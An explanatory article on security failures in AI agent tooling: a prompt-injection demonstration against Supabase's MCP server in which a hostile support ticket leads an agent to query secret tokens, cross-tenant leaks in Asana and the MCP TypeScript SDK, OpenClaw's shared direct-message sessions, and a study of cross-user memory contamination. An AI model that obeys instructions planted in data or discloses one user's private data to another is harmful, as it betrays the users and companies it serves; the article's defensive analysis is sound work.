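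**Separate contexts** keep the tickets away from the model that writes queries. A commenter in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), a discussion of the demonstration, proposed reading tickets in one context and running SQL in another, with ordinary code between them to enforce rules.

Suppose the company wants to count complaints by type. One model reads each ticket and has no tools. The code accepts only a ticket number and one of five categories from that model and rejects everything else. A second model, which never sees the ticket, can query the database using those results. At worst, a hostile ticket ends up in the wrong category. If the code passed on a written summary instead, the summary could include the attacker's instructions.

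The commenter pointed out that Cursor has only one context, so its users couldn't do this. Supabase recommends a related design, CaMeL, to companies that run their own agent software. In CaMeL, one model handles untrusted text in quarantine while another decides which actions to take.

This approach makes the agent less flexible. A developer who asks an agent to "read this bug report and fix the cause" wants the report to influence what the agent does next, and the ordinary code can't easily distinguish that influence from an attacker's.

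Limiting the server to one project is still sensible, although it wouldn't have stopped the demonstrated attack. Without the limit, Supabase gives the server access to every project in the organisation, so a ticket in one application might expose the data of another.

### Warnings and approval

Supabase's first response to the problem included wrapping query results in text that tells the model not to follow commands in them. The `execute_sql` description listed on Claude Marketplaces has a similar warning. Supabase tested the wrapping on less capable models, which are easier to mislead, and tried using a model to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

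The commenter who proposed separate contexts doubted that this could ever work and compared it to cleaning up a stranger's program before running it. The comparison is a little harsh, because a warning that stops most attacks is worth having and takes almost no effort to add. But an attacker can keep submitting tickets until one succeeds, so the warning shouldn't be the only protection for the company's keys.

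Approval is more likely to work here than with many shell commands, because a developer who asked for support tickets and sees a query on `integration_tokens` has a clear reason to reject it. Supabase recommends keeping approval on, but warns that part of a request may be off the screen and that users get tired of approving requests, as Anthropic's testers did.

Monitoring can limit the damage. Gaire and colleagues note that a support task doesn't require reading a table of keys, so an alert on that query would reveal the attack. The keys might reach the attacker within seconds, but the company could then cancel them.

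### Supabase's reply and its server today

In its September reply, Supabase accepted the main point, that connecting an agent to a live database without other safeguards can leak data. It argued that the weakness comes from how language models use tools and is not specific to MCP. This is correct, because the same agent could have run the same queries through an ordinary database connection.

The company also disputed that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, saying that the rules "remain fully enforced", although the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. This is hard to accept as a correction, because the point of the demonstration was that the rules placed no limit on the agent, even though they remained in force for customers.

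The reply's main advice was "Never connect AI agents directly to production data", meaning the live data of real users. It recommended that developers use test databases or data with the personal details disguised, which removes the private data and usually the strangers' text too. But it acknowledged that many people who build software by instructing an agent have only the live database and no security team.

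The server's safer settings are still optional. Supabase recommends read-only mode and limiting the server to a single project, and its dashboard fills in both settings when it generates the server's address. But the basic address in the server's README includes neither, so a developer who copies it gives the agent write access to every project in the organisation. Supabase's documentation now uses a hostile support ticket as its example of prompt injection and says that the warnings around results are "not foolproof".

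In October 2026, Supabase (2026) announced a stronger control that lets developers limit an access token, the credential a program uses to log in, to particular projects and permissions. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) explains that the MCP server checks these permissions on every tool call and keeps queries read-only unless the token allows writing. In August, anyone who connected an agent with a token still had to give the agent access to the whole account. Supabase hasn't withdrawn the older account-wide tokens, and developers can still create them.

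The new permissions would not separate the tickets from the keys. Supabase describes each as read or read-write access to a single resource, such as the database, so a token that can read the ticket table can presumably read `integration_tokens` too. Separating the two tables would require permissions inside the database.

Restricting tokens also requires finding every indirect route to the live database. Supabase lets developers work on a "branch", a separate copy of a project, and merge the changes into the live version. Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026) reports that a token limited to development branches could change the live database by merging one. Since 12 November, merging has required permission to write to the live version.

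Supabase's advice about live data has also softened. In May, its documentation told developers to use a development project, or read-only mode if they had to connect to real data. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) invites developers to have agents check live projects on a schedule for errors, slow queries and security problems. Its instructions limit the agent to read-only access to one project.

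Nobody approves the individual calls in a scheduled check, and server logs can contain text from strangers, such as the web addresses they requested. The prompts include a warning to ignore instructions in logs and query results, but a model may disregard this warning too. Whether data can leak then depends mainly on where the agent can send its report. A private issue tracker is a reasonable choice, but an attacker could read leaked data in a tracker that is open to customers.

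Supabase now offers a row-level security design for agents that work for customers. Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher (2026), in *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server*, show how a company can offer its own narrow tools, such as one that lists a user's unfinished tasks. The customer logs in, and each call runs under that customer's identity without the `service_role` key, so a misled agent can reach only what the customer could. Developers still need other tools to work across all customers' data, and the server has to attach the right identity to every call, because Postgres applies its rules to whichever user the server specifies.

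## Asana and the MCP TypeScript SDK: answers sent to the wrong customer

Asana, which makes project-planning software for companies, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. Customers could connect it to ChatGPT, Copilot and other assistants and ask about their work in plain language. On 4 June, Asana discovered that the server could show one company's data to users at another. Asana told customers that this was "not a result of a hack or malicious activity" (quoted in UpGuard, 2025).

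According to the notice, the leak could expose "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects" within an MCP user's permissions. This probably means the permissions of the user whose data leaked, since nobody at another company had permission to see any of it. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* gives Asana's estimate that the leak affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers. Asana notified every customer that had at least one user of the MCP server, so the estimate may be the number of companies that used it.

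Asana took the server offline immediately but was slower to tell customers why. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status notices, begins on 5 June with an announcement of "maintenance". The notices first mention a bug on 16 June, the day Asana wrote to customers, and the server returned on 17 June. For twelve days customers had no reason to look for other companies' data in their chats, though UpGuard praises Asana's openness.

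There is no sign that an attacker used the flaw or that anyone viewed another company's data. That is only mildly reassuring, because a user who asks an assistant to summarise overdue tasks may not notice that two of them belong to another company. Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. By then, the data could also have been in chat histories and in summaries that people had passed on.

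Asana promised customers a formal post-mortem on request but did not publish details of the coding error, so outside explanations are conjecture. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), the security trainer Ed Skoudis attributes the leak to "a logic flaw", and his fellow editor Lee Neely attributes it to incomplete enforcement of access rules. Both explanations fit, but outsiders could not distinguish them from a cache that ignored which company made a request, or a server that mixed up two connections.

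Asana had labelled the server a beta and warned on its *MCP Server* page of "bugs, errors, or unexpected results". Customers who accepted that warning probably expected problems like poor summaries and did not expect to see another company's projects. Asana has since released a second version and scheduled the beta to shut down on 11 May 2026.

### One connection object for two customers

Developers know exactly what caused a similar leak in the official TypeScript SDK for MCP. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10. No public evidence connects the flaw to Asana.

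A server built with this kit uses two objects, which are bundles of data and functions that a program keeps in memory. The server object holds the tools. The connection object, which the kit calls a transport, receives requests from the network and sends back the answers. A developer might create both once, when the program starts:

```js
const server = new McpServer({ name: "deals", version: "1.0.0" });
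const transport = new StreamableHTTPServerTransport({
  sessionIdGenerator: undefined
});
await server.connect(transport);

app.post("/mcp", (req, res) => transport.handleRequest(req, res));
```

The `undefined` setting turns off session IDs, and the last line passes every customer's requests to the same connection object. This looks reasonable because web programs commonly create one `app` object that serves everyone, and it works when the developer is the only one testing it.

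A client numbers its requests so that it can match each answer to its question. The kit's client counts up from 0, and the connection object keeps a table of which network stream is waiting for which number. Suppose two customers, Northwind and Eastgate, connect to this server at about the same time. Each client uses 0 and 1 for its opening messages, so each sends its first tool call as request 2. In simplified form, the connection object then does this:

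```js
waiting.set(2, northwindStream);      // Northwind asks for its open deals
waiting.set(2, eastgateStream);       // Eastgate asks for its own
waiting.get(2).send(northwindDeals);  // Northwind's deals are ready
```

The second line overwrites the first. When the database finishes Northwind's query, the connection object looks up number 2, finds Eastgate's stream and sends Northwind's deals there. Eastgate's client is waiting for an answer to request 2, so it accepts the deals, and the model presents them to a user at Eastgate. Northwind's client gets no answer because the table no longer contains its stream.

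Row-level security of the kind Supabase uses would not have prevented this, because the mistake happened after every access check had succeeded. Northwind's login was valid, and the database returned only Northwind's rows.

The leak happens only if both requests are in progress at once with the same number. That is most likely on a busy server with slow tools, and short conversations make it more likely because they use only low numbers. Random numbers would make accidental collisions rare, but each client chooses its own numbers, so the server can't rely on them being random. The table should have identified each stream by its client as well as its request number.

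Other packages inherited the problem. GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions* (2026) describes a package that accepted vulnerable versions of the kit until its own version 1.1.0. The shared state included "authentication context" as well as tool results, so a tool that uses this context to decide whose data to fetch could fetch the wrong customer's data. GitLab's record is dated 1 April, almost two months after the flaw in the kit was disclosed.

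### One server object for several clients

A developer can give each client its own connection object and still leak data by connecting them all to one server object. The server object keeps its current connection in a single internal variable. When Eastgate connects, its connection replaces Northwind's in that variable, and messages meant for Northwind may go to Eastgate. GitHub's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026), the original advisory, explains what happens to each kind of message:

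- **Progress messages.** A running tool might report "Reading the Northwind renewal, 3 of 12". This reaches Eastgate if Eastgate has a request in progress with the same number. Otherwise the kit raises an error.
- **Questions during a tool call.** A server can ask the user to confirm something, or ask the client's model to write some text. These follow the same path under the same condition. Someone at Eastgate might be asked to approve a deletion at Northwind.
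- **Unprompted notices.** A message that doesn't belong to any request always goes to whichever client connected last, with no need for matching numbers.

GitHub's advisory is inconsistent about final answers, which matter most. According to its opening description, they always reach the right client, but its detailed list describes them as "affected in most cases". The list is more convincing because it traces the order of events. If Northwind's request is already running when Eastgate connects, the kit has saved Northwind's connection and sends the answer there. If Northwind sends another request after Eastgate connects, the kit saves Eastgate's connection instead, so the answer goes to Eastgate and Northwind's client eventually times out.

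The advisory's breakdown of deployments shows which servers needed attention:

| How the developer set up the server | Leak through a shared connection object | Leak through a shared server object |
|---|---|---|
| Session IDs on, new server and connection objects for each session | No | No |
| Session IDs on, one server object for all sessions | No | Yes, if tools send messages while running |
| Session IDs off, both objects shared | Yes, any answer | Yes |
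| Session IDs off, new connection object for each request, shared server object | No | Yes, if tools send messages while running |
| New server and connection objects for each request | No | No |
| Only one client, such as a code editor on the developer's machine | No | No |

The condition in the second and fourth rows may be too lenient. If final answers can reach the wrong recipient, as the detailed list describes, a server whose tools only return results isn't entirely safe either. A developer in either situation should fix the code without trying to work out whether the tools meet the condition.

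### Making reuse fail

Version 1.26.0 of the kit prevents programs from sharing these objects. The server object raises an error if the program connects it to a second client while the first is still connected. With session IDs off, a connection object raises an error on its second request. The kit also cancels unfinished work when a connection closes, so a late message can't go out over a newer connection.

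After upgrading, the sample server above would answer one request and fail on the next. That is inconvenient for an operator who upgrades without reading the notes, but a failed request is much easier to notice than an answer sent to the wrong company. To work again, the server has to create both objects for each request:

```js
app.post("/mcp", async (req, res) => {
  const server = buildServer();   // creates the object and adds the tools
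  const transport = new StreamableHTTPServerTransport({
    sessionIdGenerator: undefined
  });
  await server.connect(transport);
  await transport.handleRequest(req, res);
});
```

Northwind's and Eastgate's requests now have separate tables, so both can use number 2. A server with session IDs should create one pair of objects when a session begins and use it only for that session. This change also works on the vulnerable versions, so operators who couldn't upgrade could still stop the leak. The upgrade helps most if someone later moves those lines back outside the function to save time.

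The new errors can't detect data that the developer's own code shares. Suppose a program stores the current customer in a variable that every request can reach:

```js
let currentTenant;   // one copy for the whole program
```

Northwind's request sets the variable to Northwind, then waits for the login service. Meanwhile, Eastgate's request sets it to Eastgate. When Northwind's request resumes, it builds its query with Eastgate's name. Creating new server objects doesn't help because the variable is outside them. The developer has to pass the customer's identity from function to function within each request, or use a language feature that keeps a separate value for each request.

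### Keeping tenants apart

Keeping tenants such as Northwind and Eastgate apart takes several checks, because each one misses some mistakes.

**Take the tenant from the login.** When a user logs in, the client receives an access token, and the server can verify who issued it and for whom. The tool's code should read the tenant from that token:

```js
const tenant = verifiedToken.tenantId;
const rows = await db.query(
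  "SELECT name, value FROM deals WHERE tenant_id = $1 AND status = $2",
  [tenant, args.status]
);
```

The model chooses only the status. If the tool had a `tenant` argument, a model that was misled or made a mistake could fill in Eastgate's ID during Northwind's session. The parameterised query would accept the ID because it is a valid value. For people who work for several tenants, such as accountants, the tool can accept a choice of tenant, but it must check that the login permits that tenant.

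The server must also check that the token was issued for it. The Model Context Protocol security guidance forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for another service or passing on a client's token without checking it. Otherwise, someone with a valid token for one product could use it to access another.

**Put the tenant in every cache key.** A cache returns a stored result whenever the same key comes up again. If a tool saves its results under `list_deals:open`, Northwind's request fills that entry and Eastgate's request reads it a minute later. The requests needn't overlap, so this leak is easier to trigger than the one in the kit. A safer key starts with the owner:

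```js
const key = `${tenant}:${user}:list_deals:${args.status}`;
```

The cache key should include the user's ID unless everyone at the company may see the same deals. Without it, a sales manager's results could reach a trainee. The cache then saves less work, because two colleagues who ask the same question trigger two queries. A developer can leave out the ID for results that are the same for everyone at the company, such as its list of offices.

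Joining strings can cause collisions here too. If IDs may contain a colon, tenant `a:b` with user `c` and tenant `a` with user `b:c` both produce the key `a:b:c`. IDs in a fixed format without colons avoid this.

Under the Model Context Protocol's caching rules, a cache key consists of the request's method and the parameters that affect the result. The key doesn't include the user, so private results need a separate cache for each login. The rules also forbid caching a result that depends on answers the user gave partway through the request, because the key doesn't include those answers either. The protocol forbids servers from relying on the "public" and "private" labels as their only access control, so they still have to check each request that reaches them.

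Setting cached context to expire limits how long a mistake lasts. Microsoft suggests keeping it for about 30 minutes. The official Python SDK is stricter with results covered by the protocol's rules, which it marks as out of date immediately by default.

A row-level security rule in the database can still hold back other tenants' rows if one of fifty tools lacks the `tenant_id` condition. As with Supabase, this works only if the server tells the database which tenant is making the request and uses a role that must obey the rules. For customers with strict requirements, Microsoft suggests separate networks or even separate physical machines. These cost more to run but would also limit faults like the one in the SDK, provided each tenant has its own copy of the server program.

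A company that logs which tenant asked and whose data went out can find misdirected answers afterwards. The server can also compare the two just before sending an answer and refuse if they differ. For that check, it has to identify the recipient from the stream that will carry the answer. The tool's own record wouldn't have helped in the SDK's case, because the tool had the right customer all along.

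These rules apply to users who should share nothing. Some agents deliberately let users share a session, as OpenClaw does for direct messages, or contribute to the same memory.

### Testing with two tenants at once

Tests that use one customer at a time can't find most of these faults. The sample server would pass any number of them, even if the tester logged in as Northwind in the morning and as Eastgate in the afternoon. The test has to make the requests overlap:

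```js
const [a, b] = await Promise.all([
  clientA.callTool({ name: "list_deals", arguments: { status: "open" } }),
  clientB.callTool({ name: "list_deals", arguments: { status: "open" } })
]);
```

`Promise.all` starts both calls without waiting for the first to finish. Before the test, the developer creates two tenants and gives each one a deal with a distinctive name, such as DEAL-A and DEAL-B. The test fails if either answer contains the other tenant's deal or never arrives. Both clients should be new so that they use the same request numbers, and the tool should pause for a second before answering so that the calls overlap.

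The test should run the calls many times, since their finishing order can vary. It should also inspect progress messages and questions to the user, which may go to the wrong tenant even when the final answers don't. To check the cache, the second tenant should repeat the first tenant's question after the first has its answer.

### Why a session ID doesn't prove identity

Before July 2026, a client sent its session ID in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, often alongside a login token that identifies the user. A developer can therefore easily make the mistake of validating the token and using the session ID to find the conversation without checking that the conversation belongs to the token's owner.

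GitHub's advisory contains sample code with this gap. To show how to create a pair of objects per session, it looks up the session ID from the header in a table and uses whatever pair it finds there. The sample is about object reuse and leaves out logins altogether, but a developer might copy it into a server that has them. A user at Eastgate with a valid login and one of Northwind's session IDs would then be connected to Northwind's session. The missing check takes one line:

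```js
if (session.userId !== verifiedToken.userId) return res.sendStatus(403);
```

The server refuses the request unless the current user owns the session. A long random session ID is hard to guess, but it can still leak through a log, a screenshot or a support ticket, and this check stops anyone but the owner from using it.

The handles that replaced session IDs need the same check. The protocol's guidance also recommends making them random and letting them expire.

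### What the July 2026 specification changes

The July revision that removed session IDs also dropped the opening handshake, so each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Any copy of a server can therefore handle any request, which makes it much easier to spread a large service over many machines. Requests also normally include the client program's name and version, such as "my-app" 1.0. The client supplies these details, and they can't be used to verify the user, whose token is still sent separately.

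Removing sessions doesn't by itself keep customers' data separate. The SDK's leak was most common on servers that had already turned sessions off. Creating new objects for each request provides the protection, and the SDK's newer version makes that the easy choice. In *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, Vaswani (2026) converts an older server to the new design. The developer now gives the SDK a function that builds a server object, and the SDK calls it for every request. The server no longer needs its own table of sessions or the code that cleaned it up.

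The revision also makes it harder to send a question to the wrong person. A server that needs the user's confirmation now returns the question as its reply to the original request, and the client sends the request again with the answer, so the server no longer has to keep track of which connection to use for the question. Inian Parameshwaran, Supabase's head of product, says in the Model Context Protocol release post that this will let Supabase's server ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data.

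But the client now holds some of the server's notes between the two requests. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the question "Delete 3 files?" comes with an encoded string for the client to send back. Anyone can decode the string to read the step number and the names of the three files, or change a file name and re-encode the string. A server should therefore treat the returned notes as untrusted input. It can sign them to make any change detectable, and it should again take the tenant from the token.

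An earlier version of the protocol's extension for long-running jobs let a client request a list of jobs. The maintainers removed this feature because they saw no safe way to keep it. Without sessions, the protocol has no general way to decide which jobs belong on a particular client's list, so a carelessly written server might have listed everyone's. A client can now look up a job only if it has the job's handle. This is less convenient for a client that loses the handle, but accidentally listing every customer's jobs would be worse.

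The TypeScript SDK can still serve older clients. In Vaswani's example, the new server answers them without sessions by default, which suits tools that keep no state between calls. A company whose older clients depend on sessions has to run its old server alongside the new one, and should keep the old server's check on session owners until the last of those clients is gone.

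## OpenClaw's shared session for direct messages

In OpenClaw, one person's private messages can reach another person while the code works as its developers intended, whereas the TypeScript SDK sent answers to the wrong customer because of a bug. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's devices. People write to it through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and Slack. A central program, the gateway, receives the messages and stores the conversations.

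By default, the gateway puts all direct messages to an agent into one conversation, called the main session. OpenClaw's *The main session* presents this as the natural design for a personal agent. The owner can ask something on a phone and follow up from a laptop in a different app, and the agent still has the earlier messages. The design assumes that every direct message comes from the same person.

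### Alice's appointment and Bob's question

OpenSkyNet's *Session Management*, a copy of an earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation, gives an example of what happens when that assumption is wrong. Alice writes to the agent about a medical appointment. Bob then asks the same agent, "What were we talking about?" The model receives both messages as part of one conversation, so it may tell Bob about the appointment.

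The model can reveal Alice's appointment even if Bob isn't malicious and the reply goes to the person who asked. The model might withhold the appointment, but then Alice's privacy depends on the model's judgement every time Bob writes.

Bob could also learn about group chats he doesn't belong to. Each group has its own session by default, but the gateway adds short notices of group activity to the main session. Whatever Bob writes also stays in the context when the agent next does something for Alice.

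Alice's message also stays in the shared conversation for longer than it used to. In January 2026, the gateway started a new conversation whenever an hour passed without a message. A later version started one at 4 a.m. every day. Now the gateway starts one only when the owner asks, and it summarises older messages when the conversation grows too long. Bob could ask his question weeks later and still get an answer if the summary includes the appointment.

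Strangers can't normally do this. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the sender's messages until the owner approves the code. So the people at risk are mostly those the owner has approved, such as relatives and colleagues.

### How a session key separates people

The gateway uses a session key, a short string, to decide which stored conversation a message joins. Suppose the agent is called `main`, Alice's Telegram ID is 111 and Bob's is 222. By default, both of their messages produce the same key:

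```text
agent:main:main
```

With a setting called `per-channel-peer`, they produce different keys:

```text
agent:main:telegram:direct:111
agent:main:telegram:direct:222
```

A channel is a messaging app, and a peer is the person sending the message. Bob's first message now starts a new conversation, with no history about Alice.

The owner chooses among four settings through an option called `session.dmScope` ("DM" stands for direct message). The table shows the key for Alice's messages to an agent that has a Telegram account named `work`:

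| Setting | Alice's key | Who is kept apart | Continuity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | `agent:main:main` | Nobody | None |
| `per-peer` | `agent:main:direct:111` | Senders with different IDs | Between apps where one person has different IDs |
| `per-channel-peer` | `agent:main:telegram:direct:111` | Each sender on each app | Between apps, even for the same person |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | `agent:main:telegram:work:direct:111` | Each sender on each app and each of the agent's accounts | Also between the agent's accounts on one app |

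The documentation is inconsistent about `per-peer`. The access-control page describes one session per sender across channels "of the same type", while OpenClaw's *Session management* describes one session per sender across all channels. The published key format doesn't include the app, which fits the broader description. It also means two people with the same ID on different apps would share a conversation, which may be why the developers recommend `per-channel-peer` when several people write to an agent.

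`per-account-channel-peer` keeps one person's messages to, for example, the agent's work account separate from the same person's messages to its home account. It doesn't separate any more people than `per-channel-peer` does.

An owner can restore some continuity by listing the IDs that belong to one person:

```json5
identityLinks: {
  alice: ["telegram:111", "discord:333"]
}
```

The gateway then puts `alice` in the key instead of either ID. According to the documentation, this joins her conversations across apps under any of the three isolating settings. But the key format for `per-channel-peer` would still contain `telegram` or `discord`, which should produce two keys, so an owner should test a link before relying on it. The owner should also check the IDs, because a wrong one would merge two people's conversations.

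Isolation also turns off a feature that lets the agent search its other private conversations for relevant context. The owner can turn it back on, but the developers offer it only for a personal or fully trusted agent. If several people use the agent, the feature could bring Alice's conversation into a reply to Bob.

### What the developers changed in 2026

The developers added `dmScope` on 16 January, when the project was still called Clawdbot. That day's documentation, OpenClaw's *Session Management* (2026), lists every `dmScope` setting except `per-account-channel-peer` and gives `main` as the default. According to OpenClaw's *clawdbot security* (2026), the same change made the project's security audit, a command that checks an installation for risky settings, warn when several people's direct messages share the main session.

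The developers then strengthened the warnings by naming `per-channel-peer` "secure DM mode" and adding a security warning to the documentation, along with the example of Alice and Bob.

In February, the set-up program began writing `per-channel-peer` into new users' settings files unless they had already chosen something else. The release notes listed this as a breaking change, with instructions to select `main` explicitly for a shared conversation.

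The developers have since reversed that decision. The set-up program now leaves the option unset, so `main` applies, and the default in December 2026 is again one shared session for all direct messages. The program doesn't overwrite an explicit choice, so an owner who installed OpenClaw while the February change was in force probably still has isolated sessions. An owner therefore can't tell from the version number whether direct messages share a session.

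Anyone can check by running the audit, which now has this name:

```sh
openclaw security audit
```

It recommends isolation when it detects direct messages from more than one person. The owner has to run it, though, and by the time a second person has sent a message, the agent may already have told Bob about the appointment.

### Tools that read other sessions

Separate session keys keep Alice's messages out of Bob's history, but the agent may have tools that can fetch them. The project disclosed this problem on 18 February in advisory GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65, which OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) reproduces. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 6.9 out of 10 and lists versions up to 2026.2.14 as affected.

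Suppose the owner has chosen `per-channel-peer`, and Bob asks the agent what Alice wanted. The model can call `sessions_list` to find Alice's session key, then `sessions_history` to read her conversation. The result goes into Bob's context like any other tool result. Both tools have worked normally, and Bob didn't need to get the key himself. The agent can also use `sessions_send` to send a message into another session.

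These tools are useful when an agent needs to read the result of a long job it started in a separate session, or when an owner wants to find something said in another conversation.

Version 2026.2.15 added an option, `tools.sessions.visibility`, that limits which sessions the tools can reach. OpenClaw's *Session tools* defines its four levels:

- `self` covers only the current session.
- `tree` adds the sessions that the current one started. The main session is an exception and can reach every session of its own agent.
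- `agent` covers all the agent's sessions, so it doesn't protect Alice from Bob if they write to the same agent.
- `all` covers every agent on the gateway.

The fix made `tree` the default, which would have kept Bob's isolated session away from Alice's. The default is now `all`, which the documentation warns can include other users' transcripts. Five days after the advisory, OpenClaw (2026) announced that `sessions_history` would mask passwords and similar secrets in its output, but the current tool returns them unmasked.

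An owner who shares an agent can restore the separation with two settings:

```json5
{
  session: { dmScope: "per-channel-peer" },
  tools: { sessions: { visibility: "self" } }
}
```

With `self`, the agent can't look up an earlier conversation from another app, even for the person who wrote it. `tree` is a reasonable alternative if only the owner uses the main session, because it still lets the owner's agent find things in the other conversations.

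Neither setting covers the agent's long-term memory. The gateway loads `MEMORY.md`, a file of lasting notes, into every new session, and the agent can also search its daily notes. If the agent writes Alice's appointment into one of these files, the appointment may reach Bob's session even if the agent never calls a session tool.

On a default installation, the agent can also read transcripts through the shell, because it can run commands without approval on the gateway's machine, where the transcripts are stored. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox helps. By default, sandboxing also limits a session's use of the session tools to sessions it started, but unsandboxed agents can still read the sandboxed session's transcript.

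### Configuration problem or unsafe default?

The developers don't regard any of this as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one owner, or a team whose members trust each other, per gateway. It describes the session key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token", so, like an MCP session ID, the key doesn't prove who may read the conversation. The developers close reports that treat gateway-wide session access as a flaw in itself. For users who may be hostile to one another, they recommend separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

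This position is at least consistent. Everyone who can write to an agent can ask it to use its tools, so separate conversations would not make a shared agent safe for people who distrust each other. Making `per-channel-peer` the default might even lead owners to trust the separation too much. It would also remove the continuity between apps that OpenClaw offers its main audience, single users, who might not know which setting would restore it.

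Other guides advise users to isolate direct messages from different people. OpenClaw Tutorials, an independent guide, warns readers that they are at risk if `dmScope` is `main` or missing. This is too broad, because a person who is the only one messaging the agent gains nothing from isolation. CrabCallr's *Session Isolation*, the documentation for an add-on that lets people phone their agent, recommends `per-channel-peer` but accepts that `main` works for one person.

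The better argument for isolating sessions by default is that wrongly sharing a session is harder to notice and undo than wrongly isolating one. A single user with isolated sessions notices the problem the first time the agent forgets something, and can fix it with one line of configuration. With a shared session, Alice may never find out that Bob read about her appointment, and changing the setting can't undo the disclosure. The developers' trust model also fits her case badly, because family members may trust one another with the agent's tools and still expect their medical questions to stay private.

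OpenClaw's gateway could resolve this when the owner approves a pairing code. It could ask whether the new sender is the owner on another app or someone else, and isolate the sessions if it is someone else. Counting senders wouldn't work, because one person using three apps would count as three senders. Answering the question would take a single user a few seconds per app and leave their shared conversation intact. The question would also reach owners who never run the audit.

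The default for the session tools is harder to defend than the shared session. A single user who keeps the main session already has most of the continuity, and under `tree` that session can still read everything belonging to its own agent. Changing the default to `all` added access across agents, which matters only to people who run several agents. Owners who had isolated their users' direct messages and relied on the February default for the tools probably lost part of that protection when they upgraded.

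## An experiment on memory shared between users

OpenClaw could tell Bob about Alice's appointment because both people's messages had the same session key. A team that shares an agent may want some shared memory, so that the agent can use what it learned from one colleague to help another. Shared memory can cause mistakes even if the team has no secrets, because an instruction that suits one person may not suit another.

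*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that counts hospital patients. One user asks for last year's patients and adds that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers 2, which is correct under that definition, and stores the exchange in a memory shared by all users. A later user asks for last year's patients and means the calendar year, for which the correct answer is 0. The agent finds the stored exchange, applies the first user's definition and answers 2. The number is plausible, so the later user has no reason to question it.

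The researchers call this unintentional cross-user contamination. Nobody attacked the agent, and the first user's request was reasonable.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers tested two agents that share information in different ways. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing code that queries a database. After each task it stores the question, some background knowledge and the code. For each new question, it retrieves the four most similar entries and shows them to the model as examples. The researchers ran it on two public collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU.

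The second agent works in a simulated Slack workspace, where it posts messages, summarises articles and counts activity. The model reads the whole shared conversation, including what other users said earlier, and the agent has no separate store of entries.

The researchers wrote 34 harmless conventions, such as a request to round a hospital bill to the nearest dollar. They paired each one with up to three later tasks on a related subject, keeping only tasks that the agent could complete correctly without the convention. They ran each task three times with the convention in the shared memory or conversation, and counted the runs in which the convention changed the result.

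It did so in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack. These rates show what happens once an unsuitable entry reaches the model, but they probably overstate how often one would reach it in practice. EHRAgent's memory held only four entries besides the convention, so a search that returned four of the five was almost certain to include it. In a store of thousands, the search would have many more entries to choose from. It could still return an unsuitable one, though, because colleagues do ask similar questions and the search favours these.

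The Slack figure has another weakness. One user tells the agent that "in our workspace" the #general channel is only for official announcements. When another user later asks the agent to post a survey in the busiest channel, it posts in #random, and the study counts this as contamination. A human assistant might well do the same, since the first user described a rule for the whole workspace. The hospital conventions are a fairer test because many include phrases such as "for our billing summary" that limit where they apply.

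### Which conventions spread

Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination:

- Semantic contamination changes what a term means, as with "last year". In another case, a user asks the agent to treat microbiology cultures as lab tests, and a later user gets the wrong list of the most frequent tests.
- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wants only "zero" or "nonzero" for a count of hospital visits, and a later user who needs the number gets "nonzero".
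- Procedural contamination changes the method. One user wants each patient counted once per procedure, and the agent later ranks procedures that way for someone who wants every occurrence counted.

On Slack, semantic conventions changed 83% of later runs and procedural conventions changed 67%, but transformation conventions changed only 20%. The model reads earlier conversations in full and easily adopts a definition or a way of working as the group's habit. Most transformation conventions on Slack concern message format, and a differently formatted message is often still correct.

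In the hospital agent, a rounding rule or a redefined term sits in one line of the stored question or code, so it spreads whenever the agent copies that entry. Transformation conventions therefore did far more harm there, changing 69% of runs on MIMIC-III and 67% on eICU. The researchers expected procedural conventions to spread less, because a whole way of working is harder to capture in one entry. The evidence for this is thin, since the procedural rate was 44% on MIMIC-III but 64% on eICU, close to the transformation rate, and most of these figures rest on three or four conventions each.

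A wrong answer is worse than no answer, because a wrong count can go into a report. On eICU, 98% of the contaminated runs gave a wrong answer and 2% gave none. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, 41% gave no answer, often because the altered code failed to run.

### Cleaning entries before storage

The researchers tried to stop the spread by having a model rewrite each exchange before the agent stored it. The model's instructions were to keep the basic task and the facts, remove personal definitions, formatting requests and working habits, and store nothing if it couldn't separate them. The table shows the share of later runs that the conventions changed, first without cleaning and then with it:

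| Data set | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked on Slack because the conventions existed only as text. In the hospital agent, a convention also exists in the code. The first user's question about last year's patients might produce this query, in simplified form:

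```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM patients
WHERE admitted >= CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '12 months';
```

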